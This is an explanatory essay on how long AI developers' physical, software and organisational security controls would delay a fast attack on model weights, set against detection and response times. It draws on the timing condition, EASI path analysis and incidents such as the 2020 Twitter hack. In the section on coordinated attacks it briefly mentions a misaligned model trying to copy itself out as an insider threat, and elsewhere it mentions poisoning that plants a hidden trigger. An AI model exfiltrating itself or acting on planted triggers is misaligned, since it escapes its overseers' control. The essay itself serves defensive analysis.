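# How long an AI developer's security controls would hold against a fast attack

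## What an AI developer protects and what makes an attack fast

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most advanced AI models. Training produces a very large set of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Developers therefore use controls to protect the weights and the research and computers used to produce them. A control is any measure that prevents, slows, detects or stops unauthorised action, such as a locked door, a login or a rule that two people must approve an action. A persistent attacker can eventually defeat any control. Against an attacker who moves quickly and doesn't much mind being noticed, the controls have to hold long enough for the defender to intervene.

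### What an attacker might want

The most obvious target is a copy of the weights. The American policy research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen copy would cost a thief very little. But the weights of a large model fill terabytes (thousands of gigabytes), so a thief has to reach them and then send all that data out over some connection. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS, points out that nobody can memorise such a file or pass it on in conversation.

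People can steal research secrets by memorizing them. A model's architecture, meaning its design before training starts, is a small piece of information that many researchers and engineers need to know. RAND observes that an engineer can carry it out of the company in their head. A spy who has seen the right document has more or less completed the theft.

Secretly changing a model follows a different timeline from stealing it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which plants behaviour that serves the attacker, such as a hidden response to a trigger phrase. Neither requires moving terabytes out of the building. However, an attacker who poisons training data must wait for the next training run to use it, and the change must then stay hidden to be useful. In the report's opening scenario, the developer discovers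 the tampering about nine months after the damage starts.

Finally, an attacker may want control of the computers, either to use them or to wreck them. The harm can begin as soon as the attacker has control, because they don't need to take anything away first. A late response can still remove an attacker who is using the machines, but it can't undo damage already done.

### The controls, from the outside in

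Two documents describe such controls in useful detail. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is the company's own account of the controls it had in place when it released its model Claude Opus 4. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for a site, not yet in existence, that could plausibly hold off the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. That degree of protection is the highest of RAND's five security levels.

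Anthropic lists layered office security, monitoring and guest management as protections for its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues would go much further, with fences and controlled areas around windowless rooms, a pair of interlocking doors at every entrance, and two cleared people present whenever anyone is inside. They also adopt a government rule that guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes where sensitive material lies open, and within fifteen where it is in approved locked containers.

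Developers also divide their networks into segments so that an intruder who gets into one machine can't easily move to the others, which is known as lateral movement. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes four zones in an AI data centre: an access zone that faces the outside world, a management zone for administrators, a computing zone where models train and run, and a storage zone. Under the SL5 draft, developers would cut the whole protected network off from the outside and isolate a "weight enclave" within it, a small group of machines at a single site that runs only tested and signed code.

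Inside those boundaries, accounts and permissions decide who can open what. Anthropic gives each employee only the access the job needs, asks for a physical security key at login, and ends sessions after a set time. An employee who needs the weights must also use the key, write a justification and get a second person to authorise the request, and the permission expires automatically. A thief with only one stolen account should therefore be unable to get the weights.

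Monitoring covers all these layers through central logs of what happens on the systems, automatic alerts for odd behaviour, and decoys that no honest employee has a reason to touch. It doesn't slow an attacker, but without it the defender doesn't know to act. It is also hard to do well at this scale. Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware in the newest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that the complexity and speed of these sites make it very difficult to spot anomalies as they happen.

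The innermost control is a limit on how fast data can leave. In its announcement *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic singled this out as the control most specific to protecting model weights. The weights file is so large that a low limit makes copying it take a long time, during which unusual traffic can trigger an alarm. Anthropic called its 2025 version preliminary and expected to tighten the limits. Thiergart and colleagues want the limit built into the physical connection so that it still holds when every other control has failed.

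### Delay, detection and response

Delay is how long a control holds up an attacker who is working to get past it. Detection time runs from the attacker's first action until the defender recognises the attack. Response time runs from then until the attacker can do no more.

These ideas come from guarding nuclear material. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, shows an attack as two competing timelines, one for the intruder and one for the guards. In this scheme, detection is complete only when a sensor has tripped, the alarm has reached someone, and that person has judged it real.

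On 19 October 2025, thieves took crown jewels worth more than $100 million from the Louvre. Burridge and Shalvey (2025), in *Louvre robbery would have been foiled if police alerted 30 seconds earlier*, reported from a French Senate hearing that a camera was filming the spot where the thieves broke through a window, but nobody was watching the feed. When the alarm sounded, police first went to the wrong place. The thieves escaped with about thirty seconds to spare (Associated Press, *Louvre thieves escaped with just 30 seconds to spare, Senate inquiry finds*, 2025).

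The rule that the Louvre narrowly failed is the timing condition:

**delay > detection time + response time**

Delay here means the delay that remains once the attack begins. The security writer Winn Schwartau applied this reasoning to computer networks. In *Time-based security explained* (1998), he gives formulas for it and writes the condition as P > D + R, where P is protection, D is detection and R is reaction. Aragon states the same rule from the guards' side, saying that the response must take less time than the attacker still needs after the first alarm.

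In this example with invented numbers, an attacker starts with one employee's stolen login and wants the weights. Finding a way from the first machine to the storage system takes 30 minutes, getting around the approval rule takes 25, and copying the files out takes 65, so the delay is 120 minutes. An alert goes off at minute 20, but the staff need until minute 60 to decide that it is real. They need another 40 minutes to find someone with the authority to cut the connection and get it cut. Detection and response therefore take 100 minutes, and the developer stops the attack 20 minutes before the copying would finish. The table shows how the result changes with different numbers.

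| Case | Delay (min) | Detection + response (min) | Margin (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 120 | 60 + 40 = 100 | +20 |
| A bribed insider grants the approval at once | 95 | 60 + 40 = 100 | −5 |
| The developer adds a 30-minute barrier before the point where the alert goes off | 150 | 90 + 40 = 130 | +20 |
| The developer adds the same barrier after that point | 150 | 60 + 40 = 100 | +50 |

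The two rows with the extra barrier are the least intuitive. A barrier that the attacker crosses undetected adds the same amount to both the detection time and the delay, so it gives the defenders no extra time to respond, while the same barrier placed after the alarm gives them the full thirty minutes.

Anthropic describes its main controls without giving a delay in minutes for any of them, and Schwartau thought nobody could honestly give one for a network. He therefore set P, the protection time, to zero and calculated the exposure time E = D + R, the time needed to detect an attack and react to it. In his example, an intrusion detector needs 10 seconds, notifying someone takes two minutes, getting that person to a place where they can act takes five, and fixing the problem takes two more. The owner then has to ask how much harm an intruder with unrestricted access to the network could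 do in those 9 minutes and 10 seconds. Setting P to zero may be about right for a research secret, but it is probably too harsh for model weights behind a limit on transfer speed, since copying terabytes takes a while even if every other control fails.

### Slow intrusions and fast attacks

Most serious intrusions by states are slow. RAND writes that most campaigns by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, and IAPS describes Chinese state-sponsored groups that stayed unnoticed in critical American networks for months or even years. These intruders succeed because they go undetected for longer than any realistic security controls could delay them, so the way to beat a slow intrusion is to detect it sooner.

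A fast attack is one whose visible phase is meant to finish before the defender can respond effectively, however long the preparation took. The attacker accepts that an alarm will go off, perhaps immediately.

Preparing an attack can take a very long time. It may include finding software flaws, recruiting an employee, learning how the systems fit together and rehearsing. Thiergart and colleagues plan for operations comparable to 1,000 skilled people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Much of that work carries over from one target to another. RAND points out that states keep and reuse the capabilities they develop, so each further attack costs them far less than the first.

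"Delay" can therefore mean either the time an attacker spends preparing or the time a control holds them up during the attack. A control might take six months to prepare for and then thirty seconds to get past on the day. Training slides from Sandia National Laboratories list the extra preparation as a benefit of layered defences, along with the extra steps at which an attacker may fail or give up, and the preparation surely deters many attackers. But when an attacker has already prepared, only the thirty seconds count towards the timing condition.

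Preparation also gives the defender a chance to detect the attack, because some of it involves the developer's own staff and machines and can leave traces there. If nobody notices those traces, a slow intrusion can become the start of a fast attack. For example, an intruder might hide next to the storage system for a year, then try to steal the weights in an hour. The defender's time to respond then starts only when the attack becomes visible, and the controls the intruder has already passed add nothing to the remaining delay.

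### What coordination adds

A coordinated attack puts several efforts on one schedule, and they may take different routes. RAND catalogued 38 ways of attacking model weights, including bribery and armed break-ins. When an attacker tries several together, security controls delay the attack only as long as they delay the route that finishes first, which is why Aragon wants protection balanced along every path. Several alarms at once can also lengthen the response time if the same few people must handle them all.

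An outsider may need days to work out where the weights are and who can approve access to them, which an insider may already know. Two-party approval stops one dishonest employee from acting alone, but an outsider who already controls one employee's account needs only one more person's approval. Anthropic said that its 2025 protections did not aim to stop insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process weights.

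An attacker could also run large numbers of AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own. Many agents can share the work of searching a network. In the invented example, a hundred of them might cut the 30 minutes of searching to five, which would help the attacker as much as the bribed insider did. They could not shorten the copying, because the speed limit applies to the connection however many agents use it, or hurry a person who takes an hour to answer an approval request. They would probably also set off alerts sooner. Some agents may already be inside. Guo and Tomlinson count a data centre's own autonomous agents as insiders. Thiergart and colleagues also treat a misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend) that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat, although their first draft has no measures specific to it.

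No one can say how long a developer's controls would hold without specifying the attacker, the target, the attacker's starting access and the defender's readiness. Anthropic designed its 2025 protections against criminal groups and corporate spies, but not against states that target it specifically. An attacker can steal a design secret before a copy of the weights is well under way. An attacker who starts with access can bypass most of the outer layers of security. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, in the newsletter attacksurfaceai, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through a contractor's access. The defender's readiness affects how quickly it can respond, which may be quite different at three in the morning on a public holiday.

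## How physical security measures delay in minutes

Engineers can measure how many minutes a locked door would delay an attacker because they can buy an identical door and test it. Testers attack the door with a chosen set of tools and record how long they take to get through. Designers then use the times for the barriers along a route into a building to calculate the delay used in the timing condition. Engineers have used this method at nuclear sites since the 1970s.

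### Timing an attack on a safe or a door

In the United States, the product-testing organisation UL rates burglary-resistant safes. UL (2009) lists classes such as TL-15, TL-30 and TRTL-60X6. TL stands for tools, TRTL for tools and a cutting torch, and TXTL adds explosives. The number is how many minutes the safe must resist attack, and X6 means that testers attack the whole body of the safe as well as the door. According to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*, a TL-15 or TL-30 safe fails if testers open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole right through it.

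These minutes are "net working time", which counts only the time a tool is touching the safe. The retailer Safe and Vault Store points out that a real burglary takes far longer, because burglars pause and change tools. For a burglar without a cutting torch, a TL-30 rating is therefore closer to a minimum than a forecast.

LPCB's *Loss Prevention Standard LPS 1175* (2020) is a widely used British standard for doors, barriers and security enclosures. Each rating has a letter from A to H, which stands for a particular toolkit and how many attackers there are. The number after it is the minimum delay in minutes when the product is locked, according to the manufacturer Architectural Armour. An F10 door should hold for at least ten minutes against the F toolkit. Until 2019 the standard had a single scale on which longer times came only with heavier tools, according to Security Magazine's *The Thinking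 Behind Recent Changes in LPS 1175*. Buyers can now choose the toolkit and the delay separately. The trade publication IFSEC Global gives the example of robbers who bring sledgehammers but won't stay long. A rating of one, three or five minutes may be enough against them.

Only 5% of the products that LPCB tests pass, according to International Security Expo (2021). Some of the failures may be early prototypes, but the figure still suggests that a manufacturer's estimate of delay is unreliable until someone has tested it by attacking the product.

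LPCB also advises buyers who want a long delay to use several layers. It considers two F5 layers more likely than one F10 layer to give ten minutes against the F toolkit. The two delays add up only because the intruder has to get through the outer layer before starting on the inner one.

How long a door delays an attacker depends heavily on how much the attacker minds getting caught. The DoD Lock Program's *GSA Approved Security Vault Doors* gives three figures for the vault doors that the American government uses: 20 man-hours against surreptitious entry, which leaves no trace that even an expert would find; 30 man-minutes against covert entry, which an ordinary user wouldn't notice afterwards; and 10 man-minutes against forced entry. A fast attacker accepts being detected and forces the door, which is 120 times faster than entering without a trace. If two people can work on the door at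 once, ten man-minutes may mean only five minutes on the clock.

### How uncertain the minutes are

A rating shows only that a barrier met a set threshold. To estimate how long a real intruder would take, engineers need repeated trials, which are expensive. Rivera, Robinson and colleagues (2013) report in *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* that budgets often limit Sandia National Laboratories to six or fewer repetitions of a test, and many tests have only one, two or three. Testers also get faster when they break through the same barrier several times, while a real intruder usually has one chance. An intruder might rehearse on a mock-up, but only if they know how the barrier is built.

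Rivera and colleagues used real test data for a route where an intruder would have to complete 28 tasks to get past seven barriers. They compared the usual ways of adding up the task times with a Bayesian method, which starts from a rough estimate for each task and adjusts it to fit the few trials available.

| Way of estimating the total delay | Seconds | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Half the average time for every task (a very capable intruder) | 1,614 | 27 minutes |
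| Average time for every task | 3,227 | 54 minutes |
| Average plus half (a less capable intruder) | 4,841 | 81 minutes |
| Bayesian method, middle estimate | 3,453 | 58 minutes |
| Bayesian method, 95% range | 2,295 to 14,311 | 38 minutes to 4 hours |

Even for physical barriers timed with stopwatches, estimates of the delay range from 38 minutes to four hours. A single barrier accounted for 2,279 of the 3,227 seconds in the average case, so about 70% of the total depends on a handful of trials of five tasks. A defender should probably plan around the lower end of the range, since they can't count on four hours against a competent intruder.

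The traditional halved figure is lower still, and Rivera and colleagues think that this kind of caution can go too far. It assumes that the intruder does every task unusually quickly, and the error grows with the number of tasks. An analyst who splits one job into six smaller ones and assumes a very fast time for each will therefore get a shorter total than one who assumes a very fast time for the whole job. Real intruders also get tired, work in the dark and make mistakes under time pressure, although Rivera and colleagues expect experts to suffer less from this and to vary less from one another. A site that plans for an impossibly fast intruder may spend a lot of money on the wrong barrier.

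### Working out whether the guards arrive in time

In this invented example, an intruder wants to reach a piece of equipment and destroy it. A sensor at the fence works half the time, and one at the door works nine times out of ten.

| Step | Time it takes (s) | Chance of detection as it starts | Time left as it starts (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 10 | 0.5 | 300 |
| Yard | 20 | none | 290 |
| Door | 90 | 0.9 | 270 |
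| Equipment cage | 180 | none | 180 |

Suppose the guards need 240 seconds to respond after a sensor trips, including the time to judge whether the alarm is real. An alarm at the fence leaves them 300 seconds and an alarm at the door leaves 270, so either gives them enough time. The intruder succeeds only by evading both sensors, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the guards interrupt the attack with a probability of 0.95.

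If the guards need 280 seconds to respond, the alarm at the door comes ten seconds too late. The door sensor still works nine times out of ten, but it can't help stop this attack. Only the fence sensor gives enough warning, so the probability of interruption drops to 0.5. If the guards need more than 300 seconds, the probability drops to zero.

The critical detection point is the last point at which an alarm still leaves responders enough time to save the target. In the example, it moves from the door to the fence when the response slows by 40 seconds. Rivera and colleagues describe how to find it by hand. The analyst starts at the end of the attack and adds up task times backwards until the total just exceeds the response time.

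With the 280-second response, 15 more seconds of delay at the cage would leave enough time to respond to the door alarm again and bring the probability back to 0.95. Adding those 15 seconds at the fence would not change the probability, because the intruder passes the fence before setting off the door alarm. A fence sensor that worked nine times out of ten would raise the probability to 0.9 without any new barrier. Attackers can make the same calculations, and Rivera and colleagues expect a well-informed intruder to be as stealthy as possible up to the critical detection point and as fast as possible after it.

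### Allowing for luck

So far the example has assumed that everyone takes exactly the expected time. The EASI method (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption) lets those times vary. Bennett (1977) introduced it in *EASI* as a calculation that could run on a programmable pocket calculator. The user enters the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the time for each task and for the guards' response, along with the chance of detection at each sensor and the chance that the alarm reaches the guards.

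Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, set out the mathematics. For sensor number i, let Aᵢ be the probability that it detects the intruder and the message gets through. Let Rᵢ be the probability that the guards then arrive in time. The probability of interruption is the sum, over all the sensors, of

**(1 − A₁) × (1 − A₂) × … × (1 − Aᵢ₋₁) × Aᵢ × Rᵢ**

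The terms in brackets give the chance that every earlier sensor failed to raise the alarm, so each line of the sum covers the case where sensor i is the first to succeed. To find Rᵢ, the method treats all the times as independent and normally distributed, which means that they follow the familiar bell curve. It takes the mean time the intruder still needs, subtracts the mean response time, and divides the result by the combined standard deviation:

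**Rᵢ = Φ((mean time left − mean response time) / σ)**

Here σ² is the sum of the variances (squared standard deviations) of the remaining tasks and the response, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the result into a probability. If the intruder's remaining tasks and the guards' response take the same time on average, Rᵢ is one half.

Sandia National Laboratories' training exercise *Path Analysis* (2011) uses standard deviations of about 30% of each mean delay and response time. With that spread in the invented example, and with every message getting through, the chance of interrupting the intruder with a 240-second response falls from 0.95 to about 0.65. The guards have a margin of only 30 seconds after an alarm at the door, while the combined standard deviation is about 94 seconds, so they arrive too late more than a third of the time. With a 280-second response,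 the chance is still about 0.5, because the guards sometimes arrive too late after an alarm at the fence but sometimes arrive in time after an alarm at the door. The chance therefore falls gradually between the two response times, and the critical detection point is no longer sharply defined.

Bennett and Sasser work through a similar case, in which a saboteur crosses a yard and breaks through two locked doors. A camera in the yard has a 30% chance of detecting the saboteur, and the sensor on each door has a 97% chance. Messages to the guards get through 90% of the time, and the guards take about four minutes to respond. Despite the excellent door sensors, the probability of interruption is only 0.35, because the first door alarm leaves the guards 3.6 minutes on average, which is usually too little, and the second leaves a few seconds. Improving the camera's chance of detection from 30% to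 80% would raise the probability of interruption to 0.75. Halving the response time instead would raise it to 0.91.

In the 2011 exercise, an intruder tries to reach plutonium in a reactor building and blow it up. The guards take 146 seconds to respond and have a 0.54 probability of interrupting the attack. Cutting their response time to 90 seconds raises that probability to 0.88, and adding two minutes of delay at the plutonium brings it to 0.99. Students then add a vibration sensor to the inner fence, but the probability stays at 0.99, so the site would be buying a sensor that adds almost nothing.

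### Finding the weakest route

EASI evaluates one route at a time, so a result of 0.99 for the front door does not cover the roof. Analysts therefore draw the site as a set of layers, from the public road to the target, and mark every way through each layer, such as a gate, a fence or a vehicle entrance. Sandia wrote two programs, ASSESS and later ATLAS, that search such a diagram. Each uses a library of ways to defeat each type of barrier, with the time, chance of detection and equipment needed for each method. The programs then list the routes on which the guards are least likely to interrupt the intruder.

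The number of combinations grows very quickly, so people would struggle to do this by hand. The diagram also has to include shortcuts. For example, if a vault's wall is also the building's outside wall, an intruder can skip everything in between. Rivera and colleagues trust these programs to rank routes of similar length, but they treat the probabilities with "significant skepticism" because the programs represent each time with a single cautious value. Simulations that send imaginary intruders through the site at random can be more realistic, but they can't guarantee finding the worst route.

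### Five minutes, fifteen minutes and AI data centres

The alarm limits in the SL5 draft, five minutes for open material and 15 for material in locked containers, come from ICD 705, the directive on how American agencies build and guard the rooms that hold their most sensitive intelligence. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) sets out the detailed rules. Inside the United States, guards have 15 minutes to respond even for open material if the site has "security in depth".

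The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) defines security in depth as outer layers that make it more likely that an intruder is detected before breaking into the room. The regulation applies the idea of a critical detection point by allowing guards more time to respond when the alarm is likely to come earlier.

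The rules for many rooms abroad also specify a delay, so they can be checked against the timing condition. The outer walls must resist forced entry for five minutes. Where material lies in the open, guards must also arrive within five minutes, which leaves no margin if the first alarm comes when the intruder starts on the wall. Where material is in locked containers, guards may take 15 minutes, so the container must provide the other ten. The DoD Lock Program credits a Class 5 container with ten minutes of resistance to forced entry beyond the protection of a Class 6 container, which brings the total to exactly 15 minutes and again leaves no margin. Any margin has to come from guards arriving early or from an alarm further out, which may be why the Office of the Director of National Intelligence requires security in depth abroad.

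The government's rule makes an exception for openly stored material at sites with security in depth. Thiergart and colleagues also want security in depth, but their draft leaves out the exception, so it is stricter on this point. The five-minute limit would presumably apply to a server that holds model weights, because the server runs day and night and can't be locked in a safe when the staff go home.

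However, Thiergart and colleagues don't specify how many minutes the walls, doors and server racks must hold. A site could meet the five-minute limit every time and still fail to stop an intruder who needs only four. To know whether five minutes is fast enough, the designers would have to test how long the barriers between the first reliable alarm and the machines hold, and then do the calculation above.

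Very little is public about how well existing AI data centres would withstand a physical attack. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards with the needs of sites that train frontier models. It concludes that the standards weren't written for such sites, and that operators must either treat them like ordinary data centres or improvise. It adds that physical attacks matter more when the attacker is a state, and that the usual standards rarely do enough about emanations, the stray signals from equipment that can reveal what it is processing. Guo and Tomlinson's draft leaves the site perimeter, the building and the staff to a separate project.

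Anthropic's account of its protections doesn't include barrier times, sensor performance or guard response times, so an outsider can't calculate a probability of interruption. AI companies may have calculated it themselves, since there are good reasons to keep such numbers private. Rivera and colleagues, for example, withheld the details of their seven barriers for security reasons.

### Where the method breaks down

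The calculation depends on the barrier on site being the same as the one tested. It also depends on the intruder being physically present, someone who must cross the yard before reaching the door and can't work on the door and the cage at the same time, so the delays add up.

Each door delays an employee with permission to enter the equipment room by only the few seconds it takes to open, and no alarm goes off. For this reason, Sicherman's *Evaluating Late Detection Capability Against Diverse Insider Adversaries* models the chance that later checks, such as inventories, reveal that an insider has stolen nuclear material, rather than a race between the insider and guards. That approach would work for stolen hard drives but much less well for copied weights, because an inventory would still find the original.

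An outsider can gain some of the same advantages through deception. Bennett and Sasser mention that their saboteur could show false credentials at the entrance, in which case the outcome depends on the chance that a guard spots the forgery. In the 2011 Sandia exercise, students must assume a stolen badge and PIN at one entrance. Analysts can include such cases if they think of them, but the strength of the door no longer matters much, and how easily a tired guard believes a story is hard to test in a laboratory.

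Ratings also cover only the tools that testers used. The Singapore Police Force's *Guidelines on Forced Entry Protection* describes a certified delay as the performance expected against a specific toolset. If an intruder brings a tool outside that set, the rating gives no minimum delay. New ways through reinforced concrete are rare, which limits the problem for walls, but somebody still has to update the tests.

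EASI models an attack only until the guards arrive, so it doesn't account for attackers who overpower them. Bennett and Sasser assume that the guards can at least delay the intruder until more help comes. Sandia measures a site's overall effectiveness by multiplying the probability that guards interrupt an attack by the probability that they then win. If guards arrive in time for 95% of attacks but win only half of those fights, the site stops fewer than half of all attacks. Analysts estimate the probability of winning with simulated combat, and Rivera and colleagues report considerable debate about whether those simulations are valid.

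EASI is also harder to apply to a coordinated attack, because it assumes one intruder, or one group that stays together, on one route. Rivera and colleagues list attacks by several teams working in parallel among the problems they had not yet solved. Simply multiplying the probabilities also assumes that sensors fail independently. In the invented example, the chance that neither sensor raises an alarm is 0.05, but it could be much higher if a single power cut would disable both.

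A shared computer system creates the same kind of dependence. Gordon and Wyss (2005), also at Sandia, observed that physical security increasingly relied on computers to operate and control its parts, and that engineers needed ways to assess the two together. Someone who controls the computer behind the alarms and electronic locks might be able to turn off the fence sensor and open the door. The cage would still take as long to get through as it did in timed tests, but the guards wouldn't know to come.

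## Why software and organisational controls have no fixed delay

Winn Schwartau called his version of the timing condition for computer networks "time based security". His *Analogue Network Security* (2015) dates the model to 1994.

*Time Based Security* (Schwartau, 1999) argues against "fortress mentality", the belief that tall enough electronic walls will keep attackers out. Schwartau sets a network's protection time to zero because he thinks its owner is in much the same position as a jeweller with a plate-glass window, which a thief can break with one hammer blow.

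In his 2015 slides, Schwartau shows the ratings for safes and then asks the audience to rate their own firewall (the system that decides which traffic may enter a network) from 0 to 10. He gives many reasons why they can't. Vendors give no guarantees. Administrators don't know every way into their own network, and they sometimes forget to switch controls back on after maintenance. He concludes that a test of a network's protection is reliable only for the moment it is run.

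The security researcher Peiter Zatko wanted "a nutritional label" for programs, according to The Japan Times (2016). Such a label might help a buyer choose between two products, but it wouldn't tell a defender how long an intruder would need. At a 2016 workshop run by NIST, the American standards agency, Flater doubted that vulnerability is a quantity at all. He thought it would usually be nonsense to call one program five times as vulnerable as another.

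Stolfo, Bellovin and Evans argue in *Measuring Security* that security is hard to measure because any measure needs assumptions, and nobody has a good way to model an inventive attacker. Ratings for safes also rely on assumptions, but new tools for getting through steel rarely appear, while every newly discovered software flaw is in effect a new tool.

### Months to find, seconds to use

Most of the work of attacking software is often in finding a flaw, and an attacker who has found one may be able to use it in seconds. By contrast, cutting through a steel door takes time even for someone who has already cut through another.

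Suppose testers attack a login system for 90 days and then find a flaw that lets them in within five seconds. It isn't clear what rating the system should get. Ninety days would be about right for an attacker as skilled as the testers who starts from nothing on the day of the attack. Five seconds would be right for an attacker who already knows the flaw. If the developer fixes the flaw, neither number applies, because the next flaw might take a week or two years to find.

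Saltzer and Schroeder recognised this problem in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, where they borrowed the idea of a "work factor" from physical security. The work factor is the effort needed to get around a protection, and they showed that it is sometimes easy to calculate. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. Typing one every ten seconds, a person would need about 53 days to try them all, while a computer trying a million per second would need less than half a second. Even a simple password therefore has no fixed delay, because the delay depends on how fast the attacker can guess.

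Saltzer and Schroeder thought even that calculation can't be made for most protections. Trying every possibility may not work, so an attacker will look for a programming error or wait for a hardware fault instead. Saltzer and Schroeder found it very difficult to estimate reliably how long either would take.

An attacker who obtains the same software can also do the search on machines that the defender doesn't monitor, studying the software and practising on it for as long as they like. A burglar can practise on an identical door, but still has to spend several noisy minutes breaking through the real one.

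The thieves who robbed Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange, spent far longer preparing than withdrawing the money. Drift lost $285 million on 1 April 2026 in what it called "an attack six months in the making" (The Hacker News, 2026). The company attributes the theft, with medium confidence, to a North Korean state group. The withdrawal took ten seconds according to the SecurityWeek headline *North Korean Hackers Drain $285 Million From Drift in 10 Seconds*, and about 12 minutes according to other accounts. Even 12 minutes is about 1/20,000 of the preparation time.

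A door also stays roughly as it was when testers attacked it. Software doesn't, because developers may update it every week, and each update can raise or lower the delay. If an update happens to remove the flaw that an attacker spent months preparing to use, the delay immediately rises from seconds to months. If it introduces a new flaw, the delay may fall just as suddenly, and the defender probably won't notice either change.

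Developers can slow changes to these controls. Thiergart and colleagues propose that weight enclaves run only tested and signed code, which would make the barrier more like a door because it would change less often. But an attacker who learns which version is running would then have longer to study it before it changes.

### Identical copies and shared parts

Two identical steel doors, one behind the other, take an intruder about twice as long to get through as one. A second, identical firewall might add only a few seconds, because the flaw that gets an attacker through the first also works on the second. The attacker can also use that flaw against every other company that runs the same product, which makes it more worthwhile to spend a long time looking for it.

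*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) describes this as the main objection to relying on duplicate defences. The usual remedy is diversity, which means having different people build the layers in different ways. It helps, but less than a simple calculation suggests. If two programs each fail once in a thousand uses, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million uses. Littlewood and Strigini consider such claims of independence "rarely (if ever) correct". In experiments, programs written separately for the same job failed together much more often than independence would predict, although using several versions was still much more reliable on average than using one.

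Those experiments concerned accidental faults. An attacker chooses what to target, so weaknesses that layers share probably matter even more in security. An administrator is one of the most common things that two layers share.

Suppose an attacker has a one in ten chance of getting past each of two layers. If the layers are independent, the chance of getting past both is 1%. Now suppose the same administrator runs both layers, and the attacker has a one in twenty chance of stealing that administrator's account, which opens everything. The chance of getting past each layer is still one in ten overall, but the chance of getting past both is now about 5.3%. Adding a third layer under the same administrator would lower it only to about 5%, whereas multiplying the three chances as if the layers were independent would give 0.1%.

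Saltzer and Schroeder therefore advise designers to minimise the parts that all users of a system share and depend on. Littlewood and Strigini add that each layer should be especially strong against whatever is most likely to get past the others. For model weights, an outgoing data limit built into the physical connection fits this advice well, because an attacker with a stolen administrator account can't raise it.

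### Intruders who look authorised

A system gives an intruder with a stolen login whatever it would give the account's owner, at the same speed, so the intruder often doesn't need to exploit a flaw. Saltzer and Schroeder compare a protected set of files to diamonds in a vault, where anyone with the combination can take any of them.

Stolen logins also make detection harder. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can easily get at the papers, but only by damaging the cabinet, so the next person to use it will know someone broke in. A computer break-in usually causes no physical damage, and a clever intruder may be able to erase the records of it. A stolen login can therefore worsen both sides of the timing condition by shortening the delay and lengthening the detection time.

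### Controls that depend on people

Organisational controls are rules about who may do what, and their delay depends on how people behave on the day.

Vetting means checking people before giving them access. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting, from basic checks up to interviews with the person and their references. Only people vetted to the top level could enter the most sensitive rooms without an escort. They aren't sure that a private company can vet people well enough without government help. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reach a similar view about protecting research secrets. The experts they consulted rated recruiting or deceiving staff as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. The paper includes vetting to government standards only in its two highest levels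 of protection.

Vetting can add months to an attacker's preparation, because the attacker has to get a spy hired or persuade an existing employee to help, but it doesn't slow the attack once it starts. It's better to think of vetting as lowering the chance that an attacker has an insider.

Separation of duties means splitting a sensitive job so that nobody can finish it alone. For example, one engineer might prepare a file transfer and another release it. The delay is however long an attacker needs to deceive, bribe or impersonate the second engineer. That could be weeks if the engineer is suspicious, or the length of a phone call if the engineer is busy and the request looks routine.

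Help desks are a particular problem because their job is to get people working again quickly, which attackers can exploit by calling and pretending to be locked out. Attackers can also call an employee and pretend to be from the help desk.

### Twenty-four hours at Twitter

In July 2020 a small group of young hackers took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and other well-known people to advertise a cryptocurrency scam. The New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates several of the cryptocurrency companies involved, investigated and published a timeline.

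The attack began on the afternoon of 14 July, according to SecurityWeek's *Twitter Hack*. The hackers phoned several employees, claimed to be from Twitter's IT department and offered help with a remote-access problem. Remote working had made such problems common, so the story was plausible. Some employees were suspicious and reported the calls to the company's fraud team, but at least one employee gave the hackers their login details. IT World Canada reported that the regulator found no malware and no exploited software flaws.

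Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) explains that not all of the first victims had permission to use the account management tools. So the hackers used the stolen access to read about internal processes and find out who did. On 15 July they deceived some of those people too. Just before 2 p.m. they openly took over several accounts with short, valuable names and posted screenshots of an internal tool. Over roughly the next four hours they moved on to the accounts of cryptocurrency companies and then celebrities. They targeted 130 accounts, tweeted from 45 and stole about $118,000.

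Twitter's controls shouldn't be given a 24-hour rating, even though about 24 hours passed between the first calls and the takeovers. Much of that delay occurred because the early victims didn't have access to the tools. With the same software and rules, the hackers might have finished the same afternoon if their first call had reached one of the more than 1,000 employees who had access. The attack might also have failed completely if every employee had been as suspicious as the ones who reported the calls.

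The reports to the fraud team also mean that Twitter had information about the attack before recognising it. If those reports arrived on the first afternoon, Twitter had most of a day left to warn everyone with access to the tools.

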